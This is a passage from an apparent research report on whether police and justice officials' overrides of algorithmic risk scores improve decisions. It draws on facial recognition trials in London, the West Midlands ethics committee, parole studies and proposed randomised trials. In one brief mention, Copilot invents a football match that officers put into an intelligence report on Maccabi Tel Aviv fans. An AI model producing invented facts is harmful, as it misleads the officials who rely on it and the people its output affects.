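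Some designers would make officers do some work before accepting an answer. Zocholl and colleagues suggest splitting an explanation into parts that the user has to put together. Mehrotra and colleagues point to "evaluative AI", a proposal in which software lists the evidence for and against each possible answer and leaves the choice to the person. For a domestic abuse case, it might list the threats and the access to weapons on one side, and the months without contact on the other. An officer could challenge any item on the list. The software would not make a single recommendation, so the department could no longer calculate an override rate. These designs also take time, which a custody sergeant with a queue of suspects may not have.

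### A British experiment on felt responsibility

An officer may understand an explanation, doubt the recommendation and still accept it because the decision no longer feels like hers. Akue (2026), in a master's project at Brunel University titled *AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts*, planned to measure this in an online experiment with at least 120 people who had worked in law enforcement or intelligence. In July 2026 the College of Policing's entry for the project gave September as the completion date and contained no results.

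Participants read about a possible terrorism suspect over three screens. The case includes five warning signs, such as the person's travel, finances and online searches, and each has a plausible innocent explanation. One group sees no AI output. The other four see a simulated risk score, a suggested action and information about the model's accuracy. All participants then decide what to do and briefly explain why.

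Responsibility may affect how carefully people check a tool's recommendations. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites earlier research in which people showed less automation bias when they had to answer to others for their decisions, and relied on tools more when the task was complex or time was short. The Brunel experiment takes about ten minutes, and participants face no consequences if they are wrong, so their sense of responsibility may start out weaker than a real analyst's. With about 24 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences between any two groups. It can show whether a score changes what analysts decide and how responsible they feel. It can't show whether they catch a wrong score, because the case is deliberately ambiguous and has no right answer.

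## Second checks, written reasons and review committees

An officer with good grounds to doubt a recommendation still needs somebody to act on them. For example, a custody sergeant may know that a suspect's high score rests on a mistaken arrest. She records her objection and reason, a second person checks the reason against the arrest file, and somebody with authority decides which risk level to use. The sergeant then gets an answer, so she learns whether she understood the score correctly. If other sergeants have reported the same fault, their reports also have to reach someone who can stop the model from counting mistaken arrests.

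Departments have adopted second checks, written reasons and review committees piecemeal. Spanish officers who raise a VioGén score may add observations but don't have to give a reason. In the second pilot in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe, operators had to document any decision to override the random draw. Elgin's police department passed officers' doubts about PredPol to the company, which replied. London's Metropolitan Police added a second check before officers stopped someone flagged by its facial recognition software. West Midlands Police has a committee that reviews whole tools rather than single decisions.

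### How a written reason helps and hurts

When officers must explain in writing why they disagree with a recommendation, they have to identify a reason. "The March arrest was a case of mistaken identity" is easier to defend and check than "I don't like the look of this." Written reasons also let a reviewer distinguish officers who know something relevant from those who are guessing or prejudiced.

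Some evidence from the West Midlands suggests that people misread objections that come without reasons. Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, interviewed staff who build the force's prediction tools. The ethics committee sometimes gave these staff advice without explaining it, and one said that on rare occasions they had misunderstood what the committee was worried about. A supervisor who reads only "officer disagrees" faces the same problem.

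Requiring a written reason for disagreement makes it harder to reject a score than to accept it. An officer can accept a score with a click, but must write a paragraph to reject it, which a lawyer may read aloud after an attack. If Plainfield's officers had rejected all 80 of their daily forecasts and spent two minutes explaining each rejection, the explanations would have taken two hours and 40 minutes a day.

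A force could reduce this imbalance by also asking officers to explain a random sample of their acceptances, say one in ten. Officers could then no longer avoid all the writing by always agreeing, and the force would learn why they agree. A short menu of reasons with a box for details would save time, although some officers would always pick the first item.

Whether requiring officers to give reasons for overrides does more good than harm probably depends on the tool. A force could test this by requiring reasons at half its stations. A fall in overrides there would be welcome if officers had dropped only the weak ones, but dangerous if they had also stopped reporting good ones.

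### Checking faces in London

The Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition at ten deployments between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray observed the last six for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019). Cameras scanned passers-by, and software compared each face with a watchlist and sent an alert when the similarity score reached 0.55. Staff in a control room, usually a van, then compared the two pictures. If they found the match credible, they radioed a description to officers on the street, who stopped the person and checked their identity from a document or with a mobile fingerprint scanner.

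The software made 42 matches that the researchers could analyse. Staff rejected 16 of them (38%) and accepted 26. Officers lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. The software had misidentified 14 of the people they stopped.

| Deployment | Matches | Rejected | Lost in the crowd | Stopped, right person | Stopped, wrong person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, two deployments in 2018 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
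| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Romford, 31 January 2019 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Romford, 14 February 2019 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 42 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 14 |

Staff rejected no matches until midway through the third of these deployments. In Stratford they accepted five wrong matches in a row. At one early briefing an officer told colleagues that the technology was "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist, although the briefings also stressed human discretion. Staff grew more confident in their own judgement as the trials went on.

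Even if all 16 rejections were right, the staff caught only about half of the software's wrong matches, which would have numbered at least 30. Nobody knows whether the rejections were right, because the police let those people walk on without an identity check. The staff's mistakes came to light only when they had accepted a wrong match, and then within minutes.

A few matches that staff doubted were tested by accident. At the last deployment, street officers carried handheld devices that received alerts at the same time as the control room. According to Fussey and Murray, these officers stopped four people whose matches the control room rejected, and the control room was right about three of them. (It was apparently too busy to judge one of those three, according to the researchers' table.) In Soho, while one officer was concluding that an age difference ruled out a match, a colleague who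 had already left the van stopped the person and found that the match was correct. These cases are too few to measure the staff's accuracy, and street officers presumably chose the rejected matches that looked most convincing. But the cases show that staff sometimes rejected a correct match.

### When two opinions are worse than one

A second reviewer improves decisions only if the rule for combining the two opinions reduces the error the force wants to avoid. Suppose each reviewer independently accepts half of the wrong matches and 90% of the right ones. If both must accept a match before officers make a stop, 25% of the wrong matches and 81% of the right ones lead to stops. If either reviewer can order a stop, the figures are 75% and 99%. A force that adds a second reviewer under this rule will stop more innocent people than it did with one.

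London police drifted towards that rule. During the last deployment, they adopted a policy of intervening whenever staff in the van disagreed. Street officers frequently overruled the control room's decisions not to stop someone, but never its decisions to stop. Fussey and Murray call this a "presumption to intervene". In one stop, five plainclothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old boy in school uniform and led him by the wrists to a side street before the control room had finished judging the match. The control room then rejected the match, and the identity check confirmed that he was the wrong person.

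Time pressure made the check weaker. In Stratford, officers stood so close to the cameras that a matched person reached them within seconds. On another occasion the radios and tablets failed, so a member of the control room staff ran after the matched person himself. It was the wrong person, and a later review of the two pictures found important differences he had missed. Placing officers further away would give staff longer to think, but more people would be lost in the crowd.

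Thompson (2019) reported in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that the force attacked the findings when they came out, though it had earlier passed up the chance to respond to a draft. The headline figure deserves some scepticism because it counts every match except the eight confirmed ones as an error, including the 16 that were rejected and the four where the person disappeared. The finding that 14 of 22 stops were mistakes is firmer, and a human had already reviewed and approved the match in all 22.

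### What belongs in the log

A useful log contains the software's output, the officer's view, the reason, the reviewer's decision and the later outcome. Fussey and Murray's tables include most of this for the four Soho and Romford deployments. A force could keep similar entries for a forecast such as HART's.

| Entry | Face match in London | Two-year forecast of reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Time of the alert and similarity score | Risk level, how close the result was, and version of the model |
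| Officer's view | Whether the match looked credible | The officer's own forecast, made before seeing the model's |
| Reason | For example, "wrong gender" | For example, an arrest of the wrong man |
| Reviewer's decision | Whether to stop the person, and who decided | The level finally used, and the reply to the officer |
| Outcome | Result of the identity check | Later arrests, with any time in prison or on a programme |

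The London record is weakest on the reasons for rejections. Fussey and Murray give a reason, such as a mismatch of gender or ethnicity, for only six of the 16. Without reasons for the other ten, nobody can tell whether the software kept making the same kind of mistake.

In Soho and Romford, all nine people whom officers wrongly stopped had scores of 0.60 or below, while six of the eight correct matches scored 0.61 or above. With a threshold of 0.61, the software would have produced seven matches instead of 37. Six were correct, and staff rejected the other. The police would have avoided all nine wrong stops but missed three wanted people: two whom the software had matched correctly, and one whom it had misidentified but who turned out to be wanted for something else. It is easy to find a good threshold in hindsight with so few cases, so the force would have had to test this one on new footage.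 But no one could have identified it from a log that recorded only "accept" or "reject" decisions.

An officer can check a watchlist match at once, but nobody can check a forecast that a man will commit a robbery next year until that year is over. A second reviewer can verify only the facts behind the forecast, such as whether an earlier arrest was a mistake. The reviewer's agreement with the officer doesn't show whether the forecast was right, so the log entry has to stay open until the forecast period ends.

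The reviewer should also look at the case before learning what the officer and the software concluded. Otherwise the reviewer may do little more than pick one of their conclusions. This takes longer, so a force might do it only for decisions with serious consequences and a random sample of the rest.

### The West Midlands committee

West Midlands Police builds prediction tools in its own Data Analytics Lab. Since 2019 a committee of academics, lay members and police representatives has advised on them, normally every three months. The police and crime commissioner, an elected official who oversees the force, set up the committee. Lab staff and a senior officer present each project to the committee, which can advise the force to approve it, approve it with minor or major changes, or reject it. The committee can also ask for more information, or advise on a tool's future once there are results.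 The chief constable makes the operational decisions.

Most of what outsiders know about the committee's influence comes from a study by Marion Oswald and colleagues, which drew on 26 interviews, minutes and technical papers. Oswald has chaired the committee from the start, so she was partly judging her own work, although the study includes plenty of criticism.

The study describes no way for a patrol officer or offender manager to bring an objection to the committee. Officers who attend are there to explain a project. For example, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Minutes* (2019), a chief inspector who led on offender management came to answer questions about a model that forecast which offenders would go on to commit high-harm crimes.

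Officers can also influence a tool before it produces a recommendation. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2022) describe a project on hotspot patrols against violence. Analysts compared different areas and time periods, then added feedback from neighbourhood police teams before the final choice of places to patrol. An officer who knew that a street had calmed down could say so then, instead of having to override a recommendation later.

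#### Tools it changed or stopped

The committee's clearest success involved a model called Most Serious Violence, part of a national analytics project. It was meant to predict who would commit an offence with a gun or knife within two years. Its developers reported a figure of 54% for its predictions, and the committee repeatedly said this was not good enough. The code later turned out to contain an error, and the true figure was much lower. The project did not go ahead, partly because of the committee's objections.

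The committee also changed the offender management model. Members worried about bias in stop-and-search records, so the lab removed searches in which officers had found nothing. This affected every score the model produced. One interviewee from the lab and police group said that removing such data had not made the model less accurate.

The lab sometimes acts before the committee does. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Minutes and Advice* (2020) record that the lab had already dropped one project and that the committee praised its willingness to do so. The committee now has a wider remit and a new name, and the West Midlands Police Ethics Panel's *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* credits it with improving a chatbot for non-emergency calls. After members raised concerns, the force told callers that they were not talking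 to a person and let them switch to one.

The same annual report describes a model that estimates whether stalkers, or their victims, will commit or suffer high-harm crime. The panel was worried about large numbers of false positives and false negatives, and asked to see the project again after more work. In a December 2025 reply to an information request, West Midlands Police listed stalking models of this kind among the four machine learning tools it was using. Neither document explains what the force changed in between, or whether the panel was satisfied.

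#### When officers and the committee want opposite things

Officers complained that the offender management model left out many people they expected to see, and their complaints helped bring about a rebuild. The lab proposed adding data on suspects whom police had not charged, partly to address these omissions and partly because too many of the people the model flagged did not become serious offenders.

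Between September 2021 and April 2022, the model had a sensitivity of 75%, meaning it flagged three-quarters of the people who went on to commit high-harm crime. Its precision was 38%, so most of the people it flagged did not go on to commit such crime. These figures fit a group of 1,000 offenders in which about 54 became high-harm offenders. The model would have flagged 41 of them, missed 13, and flagged 66 other people. Its overall accuracy was still 92%, because it correctly did not flag about 880 people who did not become high-harm offenders.

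Some committee members objected to the data on suspects because they thought it could undermine the presumption of innocence and greatly increase the number of people rated high risk. The two sides were still discussing it in mid-2024. Both sides had reasonable concerns: officers were complaining about people the model missed, and the committee was worried about people it might wrongly add. A department that acted on every officer's complaint could make a tool less fair, even if officers liked it more.

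The lab's own evaluation had found that offender managers did not use the predictions much, except perhaps in borderline cases. The force's December 2025 list of four tools does not include the model.

#### Where the committee's influence ends

One police interviewee could not think of a committee recommendation they had ignored. Another complained that the force's finished tools were sitting unused because staff were waiting for the committee's permission, which it has no power to give or refuse. The committee may therefore have more influence in practice than its formal powers suggest.

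Outsiders cannot easily check whether the force follows the committee's advice. When Oswald and colleagues reported in 2024, no public document systematically recorded this for each project. The committee also had no fixed date for reviewing a tool again once police were using it, which is when officers are most likely to discover faults. One committee member wanted a yearly update on every live model but said that updates came only occasionally. The committee received the evaluation of the offender model at its November 2022 meeting, but the minutes record no comment on the fall in the model's precision.

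An advisory panel can also raise the right question without changing what officers do. The JC newspaper reported that the panel questioned the force about its use of AI weeks before officers included a football match that Copilot had invented in their intelligence report on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans. Senior officers later wrongly told members of Parliament that they had not used AI. A panel that reviews the lab's projects has little control over what an officer types into a general-purpose assistant.

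### Who can alter a police algorithm

When a force builds its own tools, its data scientists and developers are the people who can repair them. Fest, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police*, interviewed 21 of them in the Dutch police and observed four online meetings of their professional group. Most were highly educated, had been in the job for less than two years and had little experience of police operations. They had a lot of freedom. Managers often could not say what they wanted from a system, so the developers proposed something and the managers agreed.

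Fest and colleagues asked how these staff decided that a system was good enough to try out or put into use. Most had no benchmark. One had built a dashboard that turned green when a system was accurate enough. When asked where that threshold came from, he said data scientists "just kinda make up" such standards.

Fifteen of the 18 staff who discussed user satisfaction with the researchers considered it the most important test of their work. This gives officers influence, because a developer who wants satisfied users has a reason to listen to complaints. But officers tend to trust recommendations that confirm their own judgement, so they may be most satisfied with a tool that makes the same mistakes they do. One developer also found that people became much more open to a system when he presented it as a way to reduce their workload, a benefit unrelated to its accuracy.

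In the interviews, about 85% of the staff felt that responsibility was spread across the organisation. Some expected other people to catch errors, because a human always makes the final decision. But an officer using the system may assume that the developers have tested it properly. If each relies on the other, a mistake can get through without anyone looking for it.

Fest and colleagues suggest codes of conduct, quality control and a clearer division of responsibility. A force could name one person who must answer officers' objections to a given tool, and set the error rate at which that person has to repair or suspend it. The study covers a force that employs its own developers, and the researchers did not interview staff at software companies. A department that buys software may have to send its complaints to the company that supplies it.

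Officers also alter these systems, often without realising it. Utrecht University's *How the Dutch police aim to use algorithms responsibly* describes later research by Isabelle Fest, now Donatz-Fest, who shadowed several police departments. An officer who reports an incident, such as a drunk homeless person causing a nuisance, has to choose one of nearly 700 categories, and that choice becomes data for an algorithm. Some objections to a forecast are therefore objections to a colleague's choice of category, and should go to whoever can correct the record.

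### Published counts of upheld challenges

The public could judge these arrangements better if forces published how many challenges officers made and how many a reviewer upheld. The West Midlands panel's 2024/25 annual report contains no such count. Neither does the force's December 2025 reply to an information request, though the requester had not asked about overrides. Oswald and colleagues did not count officers' objections or how often the force followed the committee's advice. These documents come from one force, so an inspectorate, an auditor or another department may have published a count. The London tables, which outside researchers compiled, come closest.

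The number of upheld challenges alone could also mislead. If supervisors upheld 95 of 100, the officers may have judged very well, or the supervisors may have approved challenges without checking them. If they upheld five, the officers may have been careless, or the supervisors may have been afraid to contradict the software. A force would need to publish the number of recommendations, the number of challenges in each direction, how many challenges changed the decision and how many later proved correct. It should list repairs to the tool separately, since 50 upheld complaints about the same faulty record may need only one correction.

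## Calculating whether overrides improve decisions

A police force could calculate whether overrides helped if it had recorded, for every recommendation, whether the tool was right and whether the officer overrode it. The simplest case is a yes-or-no recommendation, such as whether a suspect will commit a serious offence within two years. Because there are only two possible answers, every override either corrects an error or introduces one.

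### The formula and two worked cases

The calculation needs three numbers:

- e, the share of the tool's recommendations that are wrong
- h, the share of those wrong recommendations that officers override
- f, the share of the correct recommendations that officers override

If officers always followed the tool, their accuracy would be 1 − e. Helpful overrides add e × h to that, and harmful ones take away (1 − e) × f. Therefore:

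change in accuracy = e × h − (1 − e) × f

The override rate is e × h + (1 − e) × f. It is the sum of helpful and harmful overrides, whereas the change in accuracy is helpful overrides minus harmful ones. In a hypothetical example of why this matters, two police forces each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 200 are wrong (e = 0.20).

| | Force A | Force B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong recommendations overridden (h) | 15% | 10% |
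| Share of correct recommendations overridden (f) | 2.5% | 3.75% |
| Errors corrected | 30 | 20 |
| Errors added | 20 | 30 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Accuracy after overrides | 81% | 79% |

Both forces started at 80% accuracy, and overrides raised it to 81% in Force A and lowered it to 79% in Force B. Overriding 5% of recommendations could raise or lower accuracy by up to five points, so knowing that Spanish officers reportedly accept 95% of VioGén's scores is not enough to tell whether their overrides help.

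Force B's officers had some ability to spot errors, since they were more than twice as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one. But the tool made four correct recommendations for every wrong one, so officers needed to be more than four times as likely for their overrides to improve decisions overall. In general, h must be more than (1 − e) / e times as large as f. For a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, the ratio is 19, so officers have to be far more selective with a good tool than with a poor one.

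Tools with three risk levels, such as HART, need an extra category for overrides that replace one wrong answer with another.

### Weighing the two kinds of error

Accuracy counts every error equally, but a missed attack does far more harm than needless protection. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, use a simple formula that allows for this:

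cost = false negatives + c × false positives

Here c is the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a false negative. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a needless intervention, c is 0.1.

Weighting errors by their harm can reverse the ranking of the two forces. Suppose a false negative counts as 1 unit of harm and a false positive as 0.1, and that Force A's overrides all lowered the risk level while Force B's all raised it. Force A's overrides removed 30 false positives but added 20 false negatives, so the force made 10 fewer errors but total harm rose by 20 − 3 = 17 units. Force B's overrides removed 20 false negatives and added 30 false positives, so it made 10 more errors but total harm fell by 17 units.

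An officer can use the same reasoning in a single case. Raising a level is worthwhile if the chance of harm is greater than c / (1 + c), provided that police action would prevent the harm. With c at 0.1, the threshold is about 9%, so officers could be wrong in 10 of every 11 upward overrides without doing more harm than good. Each false positive may do more harm, though, as police spread protection more thinly.

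Statistics can't determine c, which is how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that the choice of c can change the conclusion, using a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of a tool that recommends whether an arrested person should pay cash bail. They compared the judge's own decisions with always following the tool. When the outcome was new violent crime, the judge's decisions were clearly preferable only if a false positive was at least 0.35 times as bad as a false negative. When it was a missed court date, the threshold was 1.63. A police force should therefore choose c before it sees any results, or it may be tempted to pick the value that makes its officers or its software look good.

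### Why the inputs are hard to observe

A decision often prevents anyone from observing the outcome needed to judge it. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody can find out whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Police face a version of it when protection or extra patrols prevent the harm a tool predicted.

The missing outcomes can make a study almost useless. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large American city. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on how many of the detained defendants, from none to all, would have missed court or faced a new arrest if released.

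The researchers got around the problem by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to defendants more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone with a given risk score, so their cases indicate roughly what the people detained by stricter judges would have done if released. The researchers extrapolated from this pattern to a hypothetical judge who released everyone. They could then compare each real judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants.

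The judges overrode 18% of recommendations, and overall their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Those who did better were much less likely than their colleagues to have worked in law enforcement. That is discouraging for police, but it may mean little with so few judges. A few officers' overrides can therefore improve decisions even when their force's overrides make decisions worse on average.

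A police force could use this method if shift schedules assigned suspects to custody officers more or less at random. But the bail judges had only one lawful aim, to limit missed court dates and new arrests among the people they released. Custody officers may also consider a suspect's health or a victim's wishes, so a decision that looks like a bad forecast may have had another purpose.

Incomplete crime records can also make overrides look more accurate than they were. Suppose officers lower the risk level of 100 people whom a tool rated high, and 50 of them offend again. If police learn of only 20 of those offences, the officers will appear to have been right about 80 people instead of 50. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, point out that police resources affect how much crime is recorded, and they put more trust in studies whose outcomes are measured independently of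 the police, such as missed court dates.

Officers also tend to override unusual cases. Sex offenders were 3% of people under federal supervision in the United States but 26% of those whose risk level officers overrode. A tool's average error rate may be quite wrong for such a group. If overridden cases turn out differently from the rest, the cause may be the override or whatever made the officer notice the case. The comparison between rejected and accepted PRECOBS alerts had this weakness in addition to the effect of the extra patrols.

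### Parole and probation officers

Parole officers in Georgia decide how closely to supervise people released from prison. An algorithm scores each person from 1 to 10 and recommends standard supervision for scores up to 5, high for 6 to 8, and specialised for 9 and 10. Officers may choose a different level. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were next to one of the cut-offs, where a small difference in score changes the recommendation.

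Officers overrode 26% of these recommendations, choosing stricter supervision for 1,254 people and lighter supervision for 941. Within three years, police had arrested 55% of the people moved to stricter supervision, 63% of those moved to lighter supervision and 62% of those whose officers followed the algorithm. After various adjustments for differences such as criminal history, stricter supervision was associated with rearrest rates 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower. Lighter supervision had no significant effect, though the data don't rule out a small increase in rearrests.

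According to the study, Georgia assigned parole officers to people at random, but the officers chose whom to supervise more strictly than the algorithm recommended. The people they chose had more convictions for violence than those whose officers followed the algorithm, but they were slightly older and had fewer past arrests for drugs or property crime. Assamidanov and Powell think officers picked riskier people, in which case the true benefit of supervision would be even larger than the study's estimate. The opposite is also possible, because the study counted arrests for any offense, and someone with one violent conviction may be dangerous but still less likely to be arrested than a habitual shoplifter.

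Even if stricter supervision did reduce rearrest, the officers may not have chosen the right people for it. Stricter supervision might have helped anyone near the cut-off. To find out whether the officers' choices added anything, a study would have to compare the people they moved up with the same number moved up at random.

*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020), a much larger study, reached a less favourable conclusion. It covered 259,571 people under US federal supervision whom probation officers first assessed between 2012 and 2017. Officers overrode the tool's risk level in 10.6% of cases, nearly always to raise it. About half of these overrides followed policies for certain groups, mainly sex offenders. The rest were discretionary, and each required a written justification and a supervisor's approval.

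The researchers measured how well the risk levels ranked people using the area under the curve, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Among people with discretionary overrides, it was 0.67 for the tool's original levels and 0.63 for the levels officers chose. For all overrides, including those made under the policies, it fell from 0.67 to 0.56. Written reasons and second checks did not prevent these declines. The most common reason for a discretionary override was substance abuse, which the tool already takes into account, so some officers may have counted the same problem twice.

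Cohen and colleagues considered whether closer supervision had prevented some rearrests, which would make good overrides look mistaken. They rejected this explanation because the overall rearrest rate was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels. But both rates cover the same 27,480 people, so they would be equal however well supervision worked. A better reason for doubt is an earlier federal study they cite, which found that people with overrides reoffended about as often as others with the same original level. Either the officers had not detected any extra danger, or they had and the supervision offset it.

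The Georgia and federal studies appear to disagree largely because they measure different things. The Georgia study measures what happened to people after an override and credits stricter supervision when fewer of them are arrested. The federal study treats the new risk level as a forecast, so it counts an override against the officer when someone moved to "high" stays out of trouble. Neither study can distinguish an unnecessary override from a successful one.

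### Child welfare staff who saw the wrong scores

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers an unusual chance to see whether staff notice errors. Workers on the county's child welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016 they began to see a risk score from 1 to 20 for each call. Some scores were wrong because the system had recorded zeros for information that was in the county's files. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova) compared the scores workers saw with the correct ones. The data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

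Workers often made the decision that the correct score would have supported. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. They seem to have been right to do so, because social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

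Workers were less successful at resisting scores that were too high. The tool flagged the highest-risk calls as "mandatory", so a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. Workers overrode 34% of all flags and 43% of the mistaken ones, but many of the flags they overrode were correct.

For every 100 flags, workers overrode 34. These overrides would have brought decisions closer to the corrected flags only if more than 17 of the 34 overridden flags were mistaken. If workers overrode 43% of mistaken flags, about 40 of the 100 flags would have had to be mistaken. The true share was probably lower, because most displayed scores were right or nearly right. But overriding a correct flag was not necessarily a bad decision. The county expected workers to consider more than the score, and the study used the corrected score as its standard, not whether someone later harmed the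 child.

The hotline workers had an advantage over the parole officers and judges. The fault had removed facts that workers could still find in the files, and they could also listen to the caller. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and the researchers wonder whether newer staff would do as well. The parole officers and judges had to improve on a forecast made from mostly correct data, which is harder. If police resemble these groups, an override that corrects for a mistaken arrest record deserves more confidence than one based on a feeling that a suspect is dangerous.

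### A trial that could answer the question for police

A trial could randomly vary how much help officers get with checking a recommendation. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* calls for evidence of this kind before an agency relies on human oversight. A trial could not ethically show officers false scores about real suspects, or forbid them to act when they believe someone is in danger.

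A trial could use a custody tool that recommends either releasing a suspect without conditions or imposing bail conditions, such as a ban on contacting the victim. Officers in both groups would record their own view, then see the recommendation and remain free to override it. Officers in the supported group would also get 15 minutes without other duties, the files used to produce the score, and a colleague who reads the case before learning the officer's view or the tool's recommendation. Suspects would not know which group they were in, so the support could affect their behaviour only through the officer's decision.

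The force would then compare all the suspects in each group, including those whose recommendations nobody overrode. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that random assignment makes this possible even though some outcomes are missing. Suppose each group has 5,000 suspects, with these invented results:

| Suspects released without conditions | Ordinary process | With review support |
|---|---|---|
| Committed a new offence | 400 | 380 |
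| Did not | 3,600 | 3,670 |

The support prevented 20 false negatives and 70 false positives. Nobody can count the false positives directly, because nobody can observe what suspects with bail conditions would have done without them. But because assignment was random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would have stayed out of trouble without conditions. If officers in the supported group released 70 more of these people without conditions, they must have imposed needless conditions on 70 fewer. Correct decisions therefore rose by 90 in 5,000, or 1.8 percentage points, and the force could apply its chosen value of c to the two kinds of error.

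In Dane County, the judge saw the tool's recommendation in a random half of cases. In interim results from 1,891 cases, seeing it made the judge agree with the tool slightly more often but did not significantly reduce errors. The police trial would instead test whether support helps officers decide whether to use or reject a recommendation.

The people classifying outcomes should not know the recommendation, the officer's decision or the group. Otherwise, someone who knows that an officer overrode a "high risk" score may look harder for a later offence. Those classifying outcomes should also use more than police records. *Better Together?* (2025), a randomised trial in child protection, measured hospital admissions related to maltreatment and found that giving workers access to an algorithm reduced them. In policing, hospital records would reveal some assaults that victims never reported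 to police.

Such trials are practical in busy public services. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo describe one that covered 4,752 child protection referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who received risk scores kept their discretion, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Like the trial in *Better Together?*, this one tested whether scores help, so it can't show whether the supervisors' overrides helped.

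A police trial would have to be much bigger. With 5,000 suspects in each group, a gain of 1.8 points could easily be due to chance. By a standard calculation, the force would need about 19,000 in each group to be likely to detect that gain, and roughly 60,000 to detect a gain of one point. Durham made only about 22,000 HART assessments in all, so several forces would have to take part. Assigning whole shifts to one group or the other would require still more cases, but it might be necessary to stop officers from carrying habits learned with the extra support into ordinary cases.

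The result would also depend on the tool. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulated judges who respond less to a tool when its recommendations are less accurate. In these simulations, trials with an inaccurate tool underestimated how much recommendations could affect decisions. Police would therefore need to repeat at least part of the trial after a major change to the software.

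A police force could test overrides of burglary forecasts by letting a random draw decide whether to send a patrol whenever an operator wanted to reject an alert. It could then compare later burglaries in the patrolled and unpatrolled areas to see how many the rejected patrols would have prevented. The second PRECOBS pilot randomized patrols for accepted alerts, so including rejected ones would require few new procedures. The worst likely result is a wasted patrol or a burglary that a patrol might have stopped, and a force could reasonably take that risk for a few months. The risk would be too great if the override were an officer's warning that a man is about to attack his wife.
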